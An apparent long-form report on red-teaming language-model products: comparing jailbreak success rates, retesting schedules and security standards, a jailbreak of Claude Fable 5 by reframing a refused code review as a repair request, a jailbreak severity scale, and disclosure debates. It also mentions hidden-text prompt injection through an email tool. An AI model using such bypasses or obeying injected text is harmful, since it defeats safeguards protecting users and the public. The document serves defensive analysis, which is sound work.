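If one provider tells the furniture shop that 2% of attacks on its product succeed and a competitor reports 5%, the first product isn't necessarily safer.

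The shop should first ask how many attempts each figure covers. If the 2% is per attempt, it grows to about 64% over 50 attempts, far worse than a competitor's 5% that already covers 50. The definition of an attempt also matters. Gray Swan's competitions count each message as an attempt, so a ten-message conversation counts as ten. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models for Cisco with both single messages and longer conversations, and the two methods ranked the models differently.

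Results also depend on the model version. Hand-picked attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5, but the newer model did about as badly or worse in the other four domains. A figure for an earlier model may therefore be too high or too low for the current one.

The shop also needs to know whether the safeguards were on. They were off in OpenAI's ExploitGym tests of Sol. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that they were also off when two newer OpenAI models broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run.

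A reported number can depend as much on the testers' skill as on the product. All 500 of FAR.AI's hand-picked attacks came from one person, and 77% of them were universal on Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. A provider that used only a random search could truthfully have reported 6%.

Finally, the shop should ask who judged the answers and by what rule. The Italian researchers first counted an attack as successful if at least two of three AI judges agreed. The expanded version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), added the newer Fable 5.1 and required at least four of five judges to agree. Attacks on an unchanged model could therefore have a lower success rate in the second version because the rule was stricter.

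## How often testing is repeated

A red-team result can go out of date within months. OpenAI reported that its models' score on capture-the-flag hacking challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. Anyone relying on the August result would have underestimated how much the November model could help a criminal.

The furniture shop and its provider therefore need a rule for when to test again. The usual triggers are a new model, a change to the platform, a scheduled date, and an incident or a newly published attack. With continuous automated testing, a new round starts as soon as the last one ends.

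### What each trigger catches

Suppose the provider replaces the model behind the shop's assistant. Testing the new model before launch can reveal jailbreaks that didn't work on the old one, in time to fix them. But if the shop connects a refund tool to the assistant three weeks later, a test tied to model releases wouldn't cover it. The shop also won't know to test the new model if the provider makes the change without telling it.

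A test after each platform change would cover the refund tool. It would also catch someone widening the email tool's permissions again, which would reopen the leak of customers' addresses. But it is hard to decide what counts as a change. One new line in the system prompt may not seem worth a test, and the provider makes some changes itself. Anthropic, for example, changed the classifiers around Claude Fable 5 at least twice in the months after its launch. Change-triggered tests also miss new attacks invented when the product has not changed.

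Tests on a fixed schedule pick up new attacks and small changes that nobody reported. A manager can't cancel one by arguing that nothing important has changed. However, the dates are set without regard to risk. If a shop adds a refund tool the day after its yearly test, customers could use it for 364 days before a tester attacks it.

After an incident, testers know what to look for. If a researcher publishes a new way to hide instructions in emails, the shop can try it on the assistant the same day, but by then somebody else has found the weakness and may have used it. An incident can also change the whole schedule. OpenAI introduced continuous security testing after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

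Continuous testing could detect a silent model update by the next morning, because attacks that failed the day before would start to work. But it finds only flaws that its attacks can reach, so software that sends known jailbreaks to the chat window will not find an email leak.

### How long a weakness waits

Suppose weaknesses appear at random times, testers run a test every T days, and each test finds every weakness present. A weakness that appears just before a test waits almost no time, one that appears just after a test waits almost T days, and the average is T/2. If a repair takes R days, the weakness stays open for this many days on average:

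T/2 + R

The table assumes that a repair takes two weeks.

| Tests | Average wait for a test | Average time open, with repair | Longest time open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 182.5 days | 196.5 days | 379 days |
| Quarterly | 45.5 days | 59.5 days | 105 days |
| Weekly | 3.5 days | 17.5 days | 21 days |

Moving from yearly to quarterly tests shortens the average delay before a flaw is fixed by 137 days, and moving from quarterly to weekly shortens it by another 42. Daily tests would cut only three more days. With weekly tests, most of the remaining delay comes from the repair, so the shop would gain more by repairing flaws faster than by testing daily.

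Real tests miss things. If each test has a probability q of finding a given weakness, independently of earlier tests, then testers miss it (1 − q)/q times on average before they find it. Each miss costs another T days, so the average wait for detection becomes:

T/2 + T(1 − q)/q = T(1/q − 1/2)

Suppose experts who test quarterly find a certain kind of weakness 90% of the time, and automated software that runs weekly finds it 5% of the time. On average, the weakness would go undetected for about 56 days with the experts and about 137 days with the software, although the software runs 13 times as often. These detection rates are invented, but they show how a more frequent test can take longer to find a weakness. If none of the software's attacks went through the document store, its detection rate for the email leak would be zero, and running it more often would not help.

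Weaknesses probably don't appear at random times either, since many arrive with a new version. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) invited outsiders to attack GPT-5.5. By July 9, OpenAI (2026) was inviting attacks on GPT-5.6, and by November it also had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. That is a new version roughly every nine or ten weeks.

At this pace, a yearly test covers one version in five or six. If models changed every four weeks, the test would cover one in 13. A weakness in an untested version may disappear with the next release or carry over into it, and the provider won't know which.

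### Intervals in security rules

PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard for companies that handle card data, requires penetration tests at least once a year and after significant changes, according to AWS's *r11.5 Internal and external penetration testing*. WithPCI's *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed* quotes the standard's aim of testing "as frequently as needed to address evolving and new attacks and threats". A company whose systems change quickly should therefore test more than once a year.

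The same standard requires other tests more often. Service providers that isolate card data from the rest of their network must test that separation at least every six months and after any change to it, according to PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls* (2025). The standard also requires vulnerability scans, which are mostly automated checks for known flaws, at least every three months, according to Tenable's *PCI DSS v4.0 Overview*.

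FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, also combines infrequent thorough tests with frequent, less thorough ones. It sorts certified services into classes A to D, with the shortest testing intervals for class D. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires a yearly independent assessment for classes B to D. Under Rev5, one of the two certification routes, the assessment must include penetration testing for class B. For classes C and D, it must use an independent penetration-testing team and include red-team exercises. If an assessor finds a problem with a Rev5 control, the next assessment must check that control again.

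Between assessments, providers follow the much shorter intervals in FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026).

| FedRAMP's recommended limit | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check samples of similar machines | 14 days | 7 days | 3 days | 1 day |
| Check everything likely to drift from its intended state | 3 months | 1 month | 14 days | 7 days |
| Check everything else | 6 months | 6 months | 1 month | 1 month |
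| Reduce the most serious exposed weaknesses | 4 days | 4 days | 2 days | 12 hours |

FedRAMP (2026) made these rules mandatory from December 7, 2026, but the intervals in the table are only what providers "should" do. The rules also recommend automatic checks on samples of anything new or significantly changed.

FedRAMP wrote these rules for cloud services in general. A scanner could check every night that the furniture shop's server software is up to date without sending the assistant a single jailbreak. But FedRAMP also lists penetration tests and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses, among the acceptable ways to look for problems.

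Rules written for AI are often vaguer about timing. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a set of security controls. The control on adversarial attacks against models has no fixed interval. The group's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) suggests reporting on testing at least once a year and reviewing each model's security at least every six months.

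Other controls in the matrix require monthly checks for vulnerabilities and yearly independent assessments, but only "periodic" penetration tests by third parties. A provider could meet all the fixed deadlines and still decide how often to red-team its model. For companies such as the furniture shop, which build products on someone else's model, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tells auditors to look for independent red teaming or penetration testing, and for an independent audit at least every 12 months.

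HITRUST, which certifies organizations' security, requires security assessments of AI systems before a new model goes live, before new or significantly modified infrastructure goes live, and at least yearly after that. It lists AI red teaming as one example of a suitable assessment, so a provider might meet the requirement with another kind of test that covers threats specific to AI.

Microsoft's *MCSB v2 artificial intelligence security* recommends the shortest red-teaming interval, advising customers to schedule exercises monthly or quarterly. In one of its examples, the owner of a shopping chatbot much like the furniture shop's assistant runs automated attacks at every model update and a red-teaming exercise every month. Microsoft sells some of the tools it recommends for this, and the advice doesn't describe the company's own schedule. For Microsoft's most capable models, its *Frontier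 Governance Framework* (2026) bases red teaming on analyses of particular risks, such as who might attack and what currently stops them.

### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI has moved its outside testing from fixed rounds towards a permanent programme. Its biology bounty pays for a universal jailbreak that gets a model to answer a set of dangerous questions. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited applications from July 17 to July 29, 2025, and testing of ChatGPT agent began on July 29. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) invited applications from August 25 to September 15, and testing began on September 16.

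A researcher who missed that deadline had to wait seven months for the GPT-5.5 round, which opened for applications on April 23, 2026. Testing ran from April 28 to July 27, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

On July 9, before that round had finished, OpenAI announced an ongoing private programme that would start with GPT-5.6 and accept applications on a rolling basis. It also doubled the top reward to $50,000. Earlier applicants didn't have to apply again, so OpenAI can add a new model without recruiting a new group of testers.

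The programme still covers only universal jailbreaks in biology, and only accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement can take part. The GPT-5.5 round covered that model only in Codex Desktop, a coding application, and the model has been out of scope since the round ended. Even a permanent programme doesn't guarantee testing in any particular week, because testing depends on who takes part and how hard they try.

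### Telling a real change from noise

Scores will change between repeated tests even if the product hasn't. Naik (2026), in *Responsible AI Model Evaluations*, tested seven models up to nine times each between April 10 and May 22, 2026. (Naik calls this a nine-week study, but the dates span six weeks.) Each run sent each model 400 attacks from a public collection and 100 harmless requests. Four models were included in every run, and the table gives their attack success rates for four consecutive runs.

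| Model | April 12 | April 14 | April 17 | April 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.50% | 4.25% | 4.00% | 6.75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.00% | 2.75% | 3.25% | 6.50% |
| GPT-4o | 6.50% | 3.25% | 3.75% | 7.00% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 10.00% | 5.50% | 6.00% | 9.50% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's safety results improved sharply over two days and then worsened, and the other three models' results moved in the same directions. It's unlikely that Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their safeguards by April 14 and weakened them again by April 24. More likely, some runs happened to draw more effective attacks than others. Naik also attributes much of the variation to sampling. A change in the automated judge would have had a similar effect, since the same judge graded every model.

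Comparisons between models within a run were steadier. GPT-4o Mini had the highest success rate of these four models in all nine runs, even though its rate ranged from 5.5% to 10.25%.

The runs were also rather small for detecting changes. If the true success rate is 5%, about 95% of runs with 400 random attacks will show a rate between roughly 3% and 7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 7%, testers would need about 2,200 attacks in each of the two runs they compare. The study's most alarming result, that four models were more vulnerable during long conversations in the last run, is based on only about 20 conversations per model.

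A provider that wants to know whether its product has changed should send exactly the same attacks in each test and use the same judge to score the responses. It should send each attack more than once, since a model can answer the same prompt differently.

### The case against constant testing

Someone has to read the results of each test, so computing time is a fairly small part of the cost. The agent that Dheekonda and colleagues built produced 573 findings in about three hours. If a provider ran that test every week and reviewers spent ten minutes on each finding, the review would take about 96 hours a week, more than two full-time jobs. Software could group the duplicates, but someone would have to check the groups.

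Ordinary security teams also receive findings faster than they can judge them. Endor Labs' *FedRAMP 2026 vulnerability rules make reachability a requirement* says that FedRAMP providers have 2 to 14 days, depending on their class, to evaluate a newly detected weakness, and argues that teams can't do this by hand at the usual volume. Endor Labs has a commercial interest in that argument, but serious findings do get buried among trivial ones when a test produces them faster than anyone can judge them.

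A fixed set of attacks also becomes less informative the more often engineers use it to guide their fixes. After a few months, the success rate of attacks in the shop's nightly test could be close to zero even though slightly reworded versions still work.

Frequent automated testing can also take money and attention away from expert testing. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) introduced a public scorecard, updated monthly, that covered more than 40 models with over 200 adversarial prompts each. This helps companies choose between models, and no expert team could cover that many models every month. But if 200 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%, by the rule of three.

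These are good reasons not to rely on constant testing alone, but they only weakly support going back to a yearly test. Replaying known attacks takes little effort, and most of the reviewing is unnecessary if the system reports only the attacks whose results have changed.

### Mixed schedules

The furniture shop could give each kind of test its own interval, as PCI DSS and FedRAMP do. It could replay its permanent set of attacks, including the email leak, every night and after every change to the platform. If someone widened the email tool's permissions without telling anybody, the shop would find out half a day later on average. It should also set an alarm for when the nightly run stops working. FedRAMP requires providers to treat failures in their detection process as vulnerabilities.

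Once a month, the shop or its provider could run new automated attacks that the engineers haven't trained against. Microsoft recommends updating test scenarios from sources such as MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The monthly scores belong in a separate chart from the nightly ones, because a jump may only mean that this month's attacks were better. Each successful attack that moves to the permanent set needs a new attack to replace it in the monthly set.

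Expert time is best spent testing new models and tools before customers can use them. Suppose the shop can pay for 20 expert days a year. Monthly exercises would get less than two days each, which is probably too little to find another email leak. If the shop expects four big changes that year, it can instead spend four days on each and keep four in reserve.

The shop could use some of the reserve for a yearly test by outsiders who choose their own targets, even if nothing seems to have changed, and keep the rest for incidents. When a researcher publishes a new attack, somebody at the shop should try it within a day or so, without waiting for the monthly run.

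The shop doesn't control the model and may not be able to switch off the output classifier, so the provider has to test those parts. The provider also needs to announce updates to the model and the classifiers in advance, or the shop will learn about them from its nightly run.

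## Rating the severity of a finding, and the Claude Fable 5 suspension

When someone reports a new jailbreak, the provider has to judge how serious it is before deciding how fast to act. Developers and governments have no agreed way to rate severity. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about one jailbreak, and all Claude Fable 5 users lost access to the model for nearly three weeks. Anthropic then proposed a severity scale on which publishing a jailbreak can raise its rating.

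### The suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, together with Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Only a small number of organizations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work, could use Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), outside and internal testers attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, and none found a universal jailbreak.

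On Thursday night, Amazon called administration officials to share a report on how its researchers had jailbroken the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Kahn (2026) writes in *‘Fix this code’* that Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and that its reason for testing the safeguards remains unclear.

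Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing an unspecified national security threat. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export control order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The order required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

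Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

On June 26, the Commerce Department allowed approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The department withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to new models, to notify it quickly of significant jailbreaks, and to join the vulnerability clearinghouse created under Executive Order 14409.

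### How serious was the jailbreak?

Amazon's report was private. The most detailed public account comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review the report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, but it repaired the code when the researchers asked for that instead. They then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the repairs. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so, as Kahn notes, an attacker could use the same approach to look for weaknesses.

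Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do what Fable had done. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws that Fable found. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight models that Anthropic tried on this task, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence that the technique was harmless. If the test code contained only easy flaws, a weak model and a strong one would both find them all. The more important question is whether the same request, applied to harder code, would have made Fable find flaws that other models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but the comparisons it describes cover only the flaws in the report.

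Anthropic also says the technique unlocked only routine defensive work. That seems a bit generous, because Anthropic lists exploit development among the activities Fable's classifiers are supposed to block. But a script that checks a repair may have to trigger the original flaw, so it can look a lot like an exploit.

The government said little about the jailbreak. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the jailbreak as isolated instead of fixing it or pausing access. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. S&P Global (2026) reported that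 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one.

Amazon disclosed even less. A spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. When Fable returned, Amy Herzog, the head of security at Amazon's cloud business, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Amazon's red team had helped Anthropic improve the safeguards. Herzog did not say how dangerous the original jailbreak had been.

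CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had prompted its order. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* credits CAISI with verifying that the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. But Anthropic attributes only the general praise to CAISI, so the 99% should count as Anthropic's own figure.

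Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic apparently did block the technique but made the model worse for defenders, as she had predicted. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complains that the weaker Opus 4.8 answers when defensive work trips the new classifier. Anthropic gives no rate for these extra false alarms, so it is hard to judge whether the fix was worth it.

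### What outsiders could not check

More than 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's frontier cybersecurity AI models*. They argued that other models, including Chinese ones that anyone can download, were already good at finding flaws in code. But Moussouris says she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. The other signatories had to rely on Anthropic and a reviewer Anthropic had chosen for an account of what it said.

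Without the report, they couldn't tell how difficult the flaws were or how often the technique worked. They also couldn't repeat Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, which requires the same code.

The number of jailbreaks is uncertain. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says officials had received reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable. But Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. The other companies may have called about the same one, or only to express concern.

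Amazon or Anthropic could have answered most of these questions with a redacted report that gave the number and difficulty of the flaws, the success rate and the results for other models. Keeping the wording of the request private made little difference, because Moussouris described it publicly within three days of the suspension.

CNAS suggests that CAISI and the National Security Agency handle such cases through a permanent process. They would reproduce each reported attack, try variations on it, test it on other companies' models and decide what the public could safely learn. Such a process would have let someone other than Anthropic check the company's main claim, possibly before the government ordered anything.

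### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a shared rating system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Fortune (2026) reports that the plan also includes a shared playbook for responding. The draft, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, covers only jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (informational only) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

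A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Other available tools or models can do the same | The output is as good as an expert's, or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many hacking tasks or targets it works on | One vulnerability | Many kinds of target or attack |
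| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to turn a known jailbreak into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The rater scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the rater adds up the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. The rater can raise this level but can't lower it. For example, the rater can raise it if the jailbreak will take a long time to fix or becomes more dangerous when combined with another open finding.

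*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks is rated CJS-4, and a jailbreak that produces a database attack found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

Capability gain and ease of weaponization measure different kinds of skill. A jailbreak that lets expert hackers do something new but takes days of careful prompting would score high on capability gain and low on ease. Capability gain is lower if only an expert can tell which parts of the model's output are correct, because the attacker still has to supply that expertise.

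The scale would probably not have settled the dispute over Fable. On Anthropic's account, the technique offered attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, so it would rate CJS-0 and the other three axes wouldn't matter. An official who believed that it enabled Mythos-level hacking would score it high on capability gain. The two sides would at least have known exactly where they disagreed, but they would still have needed tests on harder code to find out who was right.

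### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool that many Java applications use. Researchers discovered it in December 2021, and NIST gave it the maximum score of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for software flaws (Beraud, 2024).

Suppose that in December 2021 a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, which no other tool can find. The capability gain is large, so the rater continues. If the technique finds only this flaw, the rater gives breadth a 0. The other two scores depend on how much skill the prompting takes and who knows about the technique. The rater could then raise the resulting level, because Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

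Now suppose the same jailbreak works on a model today. Every scanner can detect Log4Shell, so the jailbreak adds no capability and is rated CJS-0, even if it is widely available online.

The CVSS base score would be 10 at both dates. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) defines that score as covering the qualities of a flaw that stay constant over time and across users' systems. CVSS measures how bad the flaw in the logging tool is, and a company that never updated the tool is still in serious danger, with or without AI. CJS measures how much a jailbroken model adds to what attackers can already do.

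Because the baseline moves, a jailbreak can drop to CJS-0 without any repair when a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. It makes sense for a provider to spend less time on jailbreaks that no longer help anyone, but if every developer measured itself against the least careful one, all of them could report falling severity while attackers gained increasingly capable tools.

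### How publication raises the score

Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak to a provider and keeps it confidential, so it scores 0 on discoverability. Six months later, the provider still hasn't fixed it, and the researcher publishes it. Its discoverability score rises to the maximum, even though the model hasn't changed. The higher total could move the jailbreak up a severity level, so publication alone could make it count as several times more serious. If the capability gain is zero, publication doesn't change the severity rating.

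As a description of the immediate danger, this is mostly right. A jailbreak known to one honest researcher can't hurt anyone until somebody else finds or obtains it. CNAS proposed a similar measure, called diffusion, four days before Anthropic outlined its own axes, so the idea isn't peculiar to vendors. (How much publication actually adds to attacks is a separate and disputed question.)

Giving every confidential jailbreak a zero is harder to defend, because one person's silence doesn't stop someone else from finding the same jailbreak. Amazon's technique, for example, would score 0 for the period when the report was private, because a trusted reporter was keeping it confidential. But the technique was an ordinary request that any programmer might make, so it was arguably easy enough to find to get the maximum score. Anthropic's description of the axis supports both scores. Ease of discovery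 should take priority, since a provider can't know who else has found a jailbreak and kept quiet.

The scale could also create bad incentives if providers used it to set repair deadlines. A provider could keep a score low by persuading the reporter to stay silent, which is easier than fixing the flaw. Jailbreaks that researchers reported privately would then wait longest for a fix, and a researcher whose report got no response would have a reason to publish. Publication also helps defenders, for example by letting other developers test their own models, but none of the four axes measures this. A severity score doesn't have to include such benefits, but a score that omits them isn't enough to decide whether to publish.

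CNAS's version treats publishing a technique as less serious than publishing a working prompt. Anthropic's description lacks this useful distinction, so under its wording a researcher who described a technique in general terms could raise the score as much as one who posted the prompt.

A severity score can also ignore whether a jailbreak is public. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* sets out a score from 0 to 10 that gives 40% of the weight to how many vendors and models a jailbreak affects, 30% to the range of subjects it works on and 30% to how dangerous the output is. The score stays the same after publication, but it can't show that a public jailbreak needs attention sooner than a private one.

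CVSS handles this better because its base score describes the worst case, and users can add separate measures for current threats and for their own systems. A jailbreak scale could similarly have one score for what the jailbreak can do and another for who can get it. The provider could then set a repair deadline from the first score and shorten it if the jailbreak became public.

### Criticism and adoption

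CVSS also shows how organizations can misuse severity scales. Resilient Cyber points out that US agencies relied for years on CVSS base scores to decide how quickly to fix flaws, although these scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach it. CISA has since replaced that approach with one based on more context.

CJS lacks some of the same context. Resilient Cyber notes that a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot poses a very different risk from the same jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's servers, but none of the four axes measures what the model is connected to. The furniture shop couldn't use the scale to rank its email leak, since the leak doesn't involve getting hacking help from the model.

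Resilient Cyber also objects that the companies drafting the scale sell the models it will rate. It would prefer that an independent project maintain the scale, such as the AI Vulnerability Scoring System from OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security risks. The article's author discloses being a founding member of that project. Its other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and AWS, as well as from NIST and CISA, so moving the scale there would reduce but not remove the vendors' influence.

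AWS, which helped draft Anthropic's proposal, welcomed it as a "first structure" for judging severity. Anthropic calls the scale an early draft and asks for criticism. For now, a CJS level in a provider's report is largely that provider's own opinion. A customer who sees one should ask for the four scores behind it, because a dangerous jailbreak that nobody has published yet could be rated "medium."

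## Whether publishing test details helps attackers more than defenders

Anthropic counts publication only as a danger in its severity scale. Many security researchers would object, because software companies have often ignored a flaw until somebody published it. This argument is much older than AI, and each side is right about some kinds of flaws. Whether publishing a particular flaw helps attackers more than defenders depends mainly on how many attackers already know about it and how long the fix will take.

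### The case for openness

In 1851, the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs came to London for the Great Exhibition and picked two of the most trusted locks in Britain. One of them, a Bramah lock, had sat in its maker's shop window for decades with a reward for anyone who could open it. Hobbs opened it in about 51 hours, spread over 16 days. Some people complained that discussing lock-picking in public taught burglars their trade. An 1853 treatise on locks, which Charles Tomlinson edited from Hobbs's material, replied that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them". Honest owners stood to learn from the discussion, because they had been trusting bad locks.

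This argument works only if the rogues already know what is being published. Publishing was also less risky because picking a Bramah lock takes great skill, so a burglar who read the treatise couldn't open one right away.

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers in *La cryptographie militaire*. One was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that an enemy could capture it without causing trouble. Thousands of soldiers might use the same cipher, so an army can't hope to keep its workings secret. But it can hide the key, a short piece of information that it can change whenever it likes. The rule that only the key should have to stay secret is now known as Kerckhoffs's principle.

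Kerckhoffs's principle is that designers should assume the enemy knows the design. It doesn't require anyone to publish the design, let alone an unfixed flaw, though people sometimes use it to argue for publishing everything. An army that found a weakness in its cipher could follow the principle and still keep the weakness secret while it switched to a new cipher.

For a language-model platform, the principle is most useful as a test of the safeguards. If customers' addresses are safe only because strangers don't know about the furniture shop's email tool, the shop is relying on security through obscurity and should restrict the tool. The principle applies less well to jailbreaks, because honest users and attackers use the same text box and no key tells them apart. A provider therefore can't recover from a leaked jailbreak by changing the key.

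The full-disclosure movement in software went further than Kerckhoffs. From the 1990s, researchers posted flaws on public mailing lists, sometimes before any patch existed. They argued that vendors would otherwise delay repairs, that attackers might already be using the flaws, and that people who ran the software could protect themselves if they knew about them. A public warning that hidden text can trigger email tools would help the furniture shop, because it could switch its tool off the same day.

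A milder version of this view is now mainstream. Anthropic endorses it for software flaws, arguing that defenders gain more than attackers from responsible disclosure, which usually means telling the vendor first and giving it time to prepare a patch.

### The case for withholding

The argument for publishing software flaws relies on good patches. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, note that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch fully removes the flaw, and many computers install it automatically. Repairs to a language model, however, are often only partial.

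Experts disagree about how long these repairs have to take. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) dispute this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Anthropic's response to Amazon's report supports their view, since the company had a new classifier running within three weeks. But Anthropic had an unusually strong reason to hurry, because its best model was offline.

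A published jailbreak may also work on other companies' models, whose makers have had no time to prepare, though this seems to depend on the type of attack. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, says in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that strings of gibberish optimized against one model now transfer less well to others, because companies' training methods have diverged. He also says many of the most effective techniques resemble social engineering, such as claiming to be a licensed expert. An attack in ordinary language doesn't depend on the quirks of one model, so it probably has a better chance of working on others.

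The third worry is that publishing prompts helps people with little skill. Picking a Bramah lock still took skill after reading about it, but anyone can copy and paste a prompt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

Jailbreaking can make a model less capable. When researchers at ETH Zurich jailbroke a model that had been trained to refuse mathematics, its accuracy fell by as much as 92%. But Gleave says that more recent work at Anthropic found almost no such loss in newer models. Someone who copies a working jailbreak today may therefore get nearly the full ability of the model.

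### Swire's four cases

Computer specialists like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while a famous wartime slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to work out when each is right. Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief privacy counselor, asked how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The answers give four cases:

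| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Different parts of a red-team report can fall into any of Swire's four categories. A well-known jailbreak that every provider blocks is in the public domain, so it hardly matters whether the provider publishes it. A warning about hidden text and email tools belongs under open source, since attackers already know the trick, but many companies don't. The signs a provider uses to spot suspicious accounts are military secrets. An unfixed jailbreak that works on several companies' models calls for information sharing, which means telling those companies but not the public.

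*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) also explains why secrecy tends to work better for an army than for a software company, using the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but anyone who survives or watches will walk around it next time and can tell others where it is. In a reply to critics on the Full Disclosure mailing list, Swire said that computer security often involves many attacks, by attackers who learn from each one and talk to each other.

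Somebody can send a chatbot thousands of prompts, see which ones it refuses and post the results online. A provider therefore can't keep the existence of an output classifier secret for long, and shouldn't rely on that secrecy.

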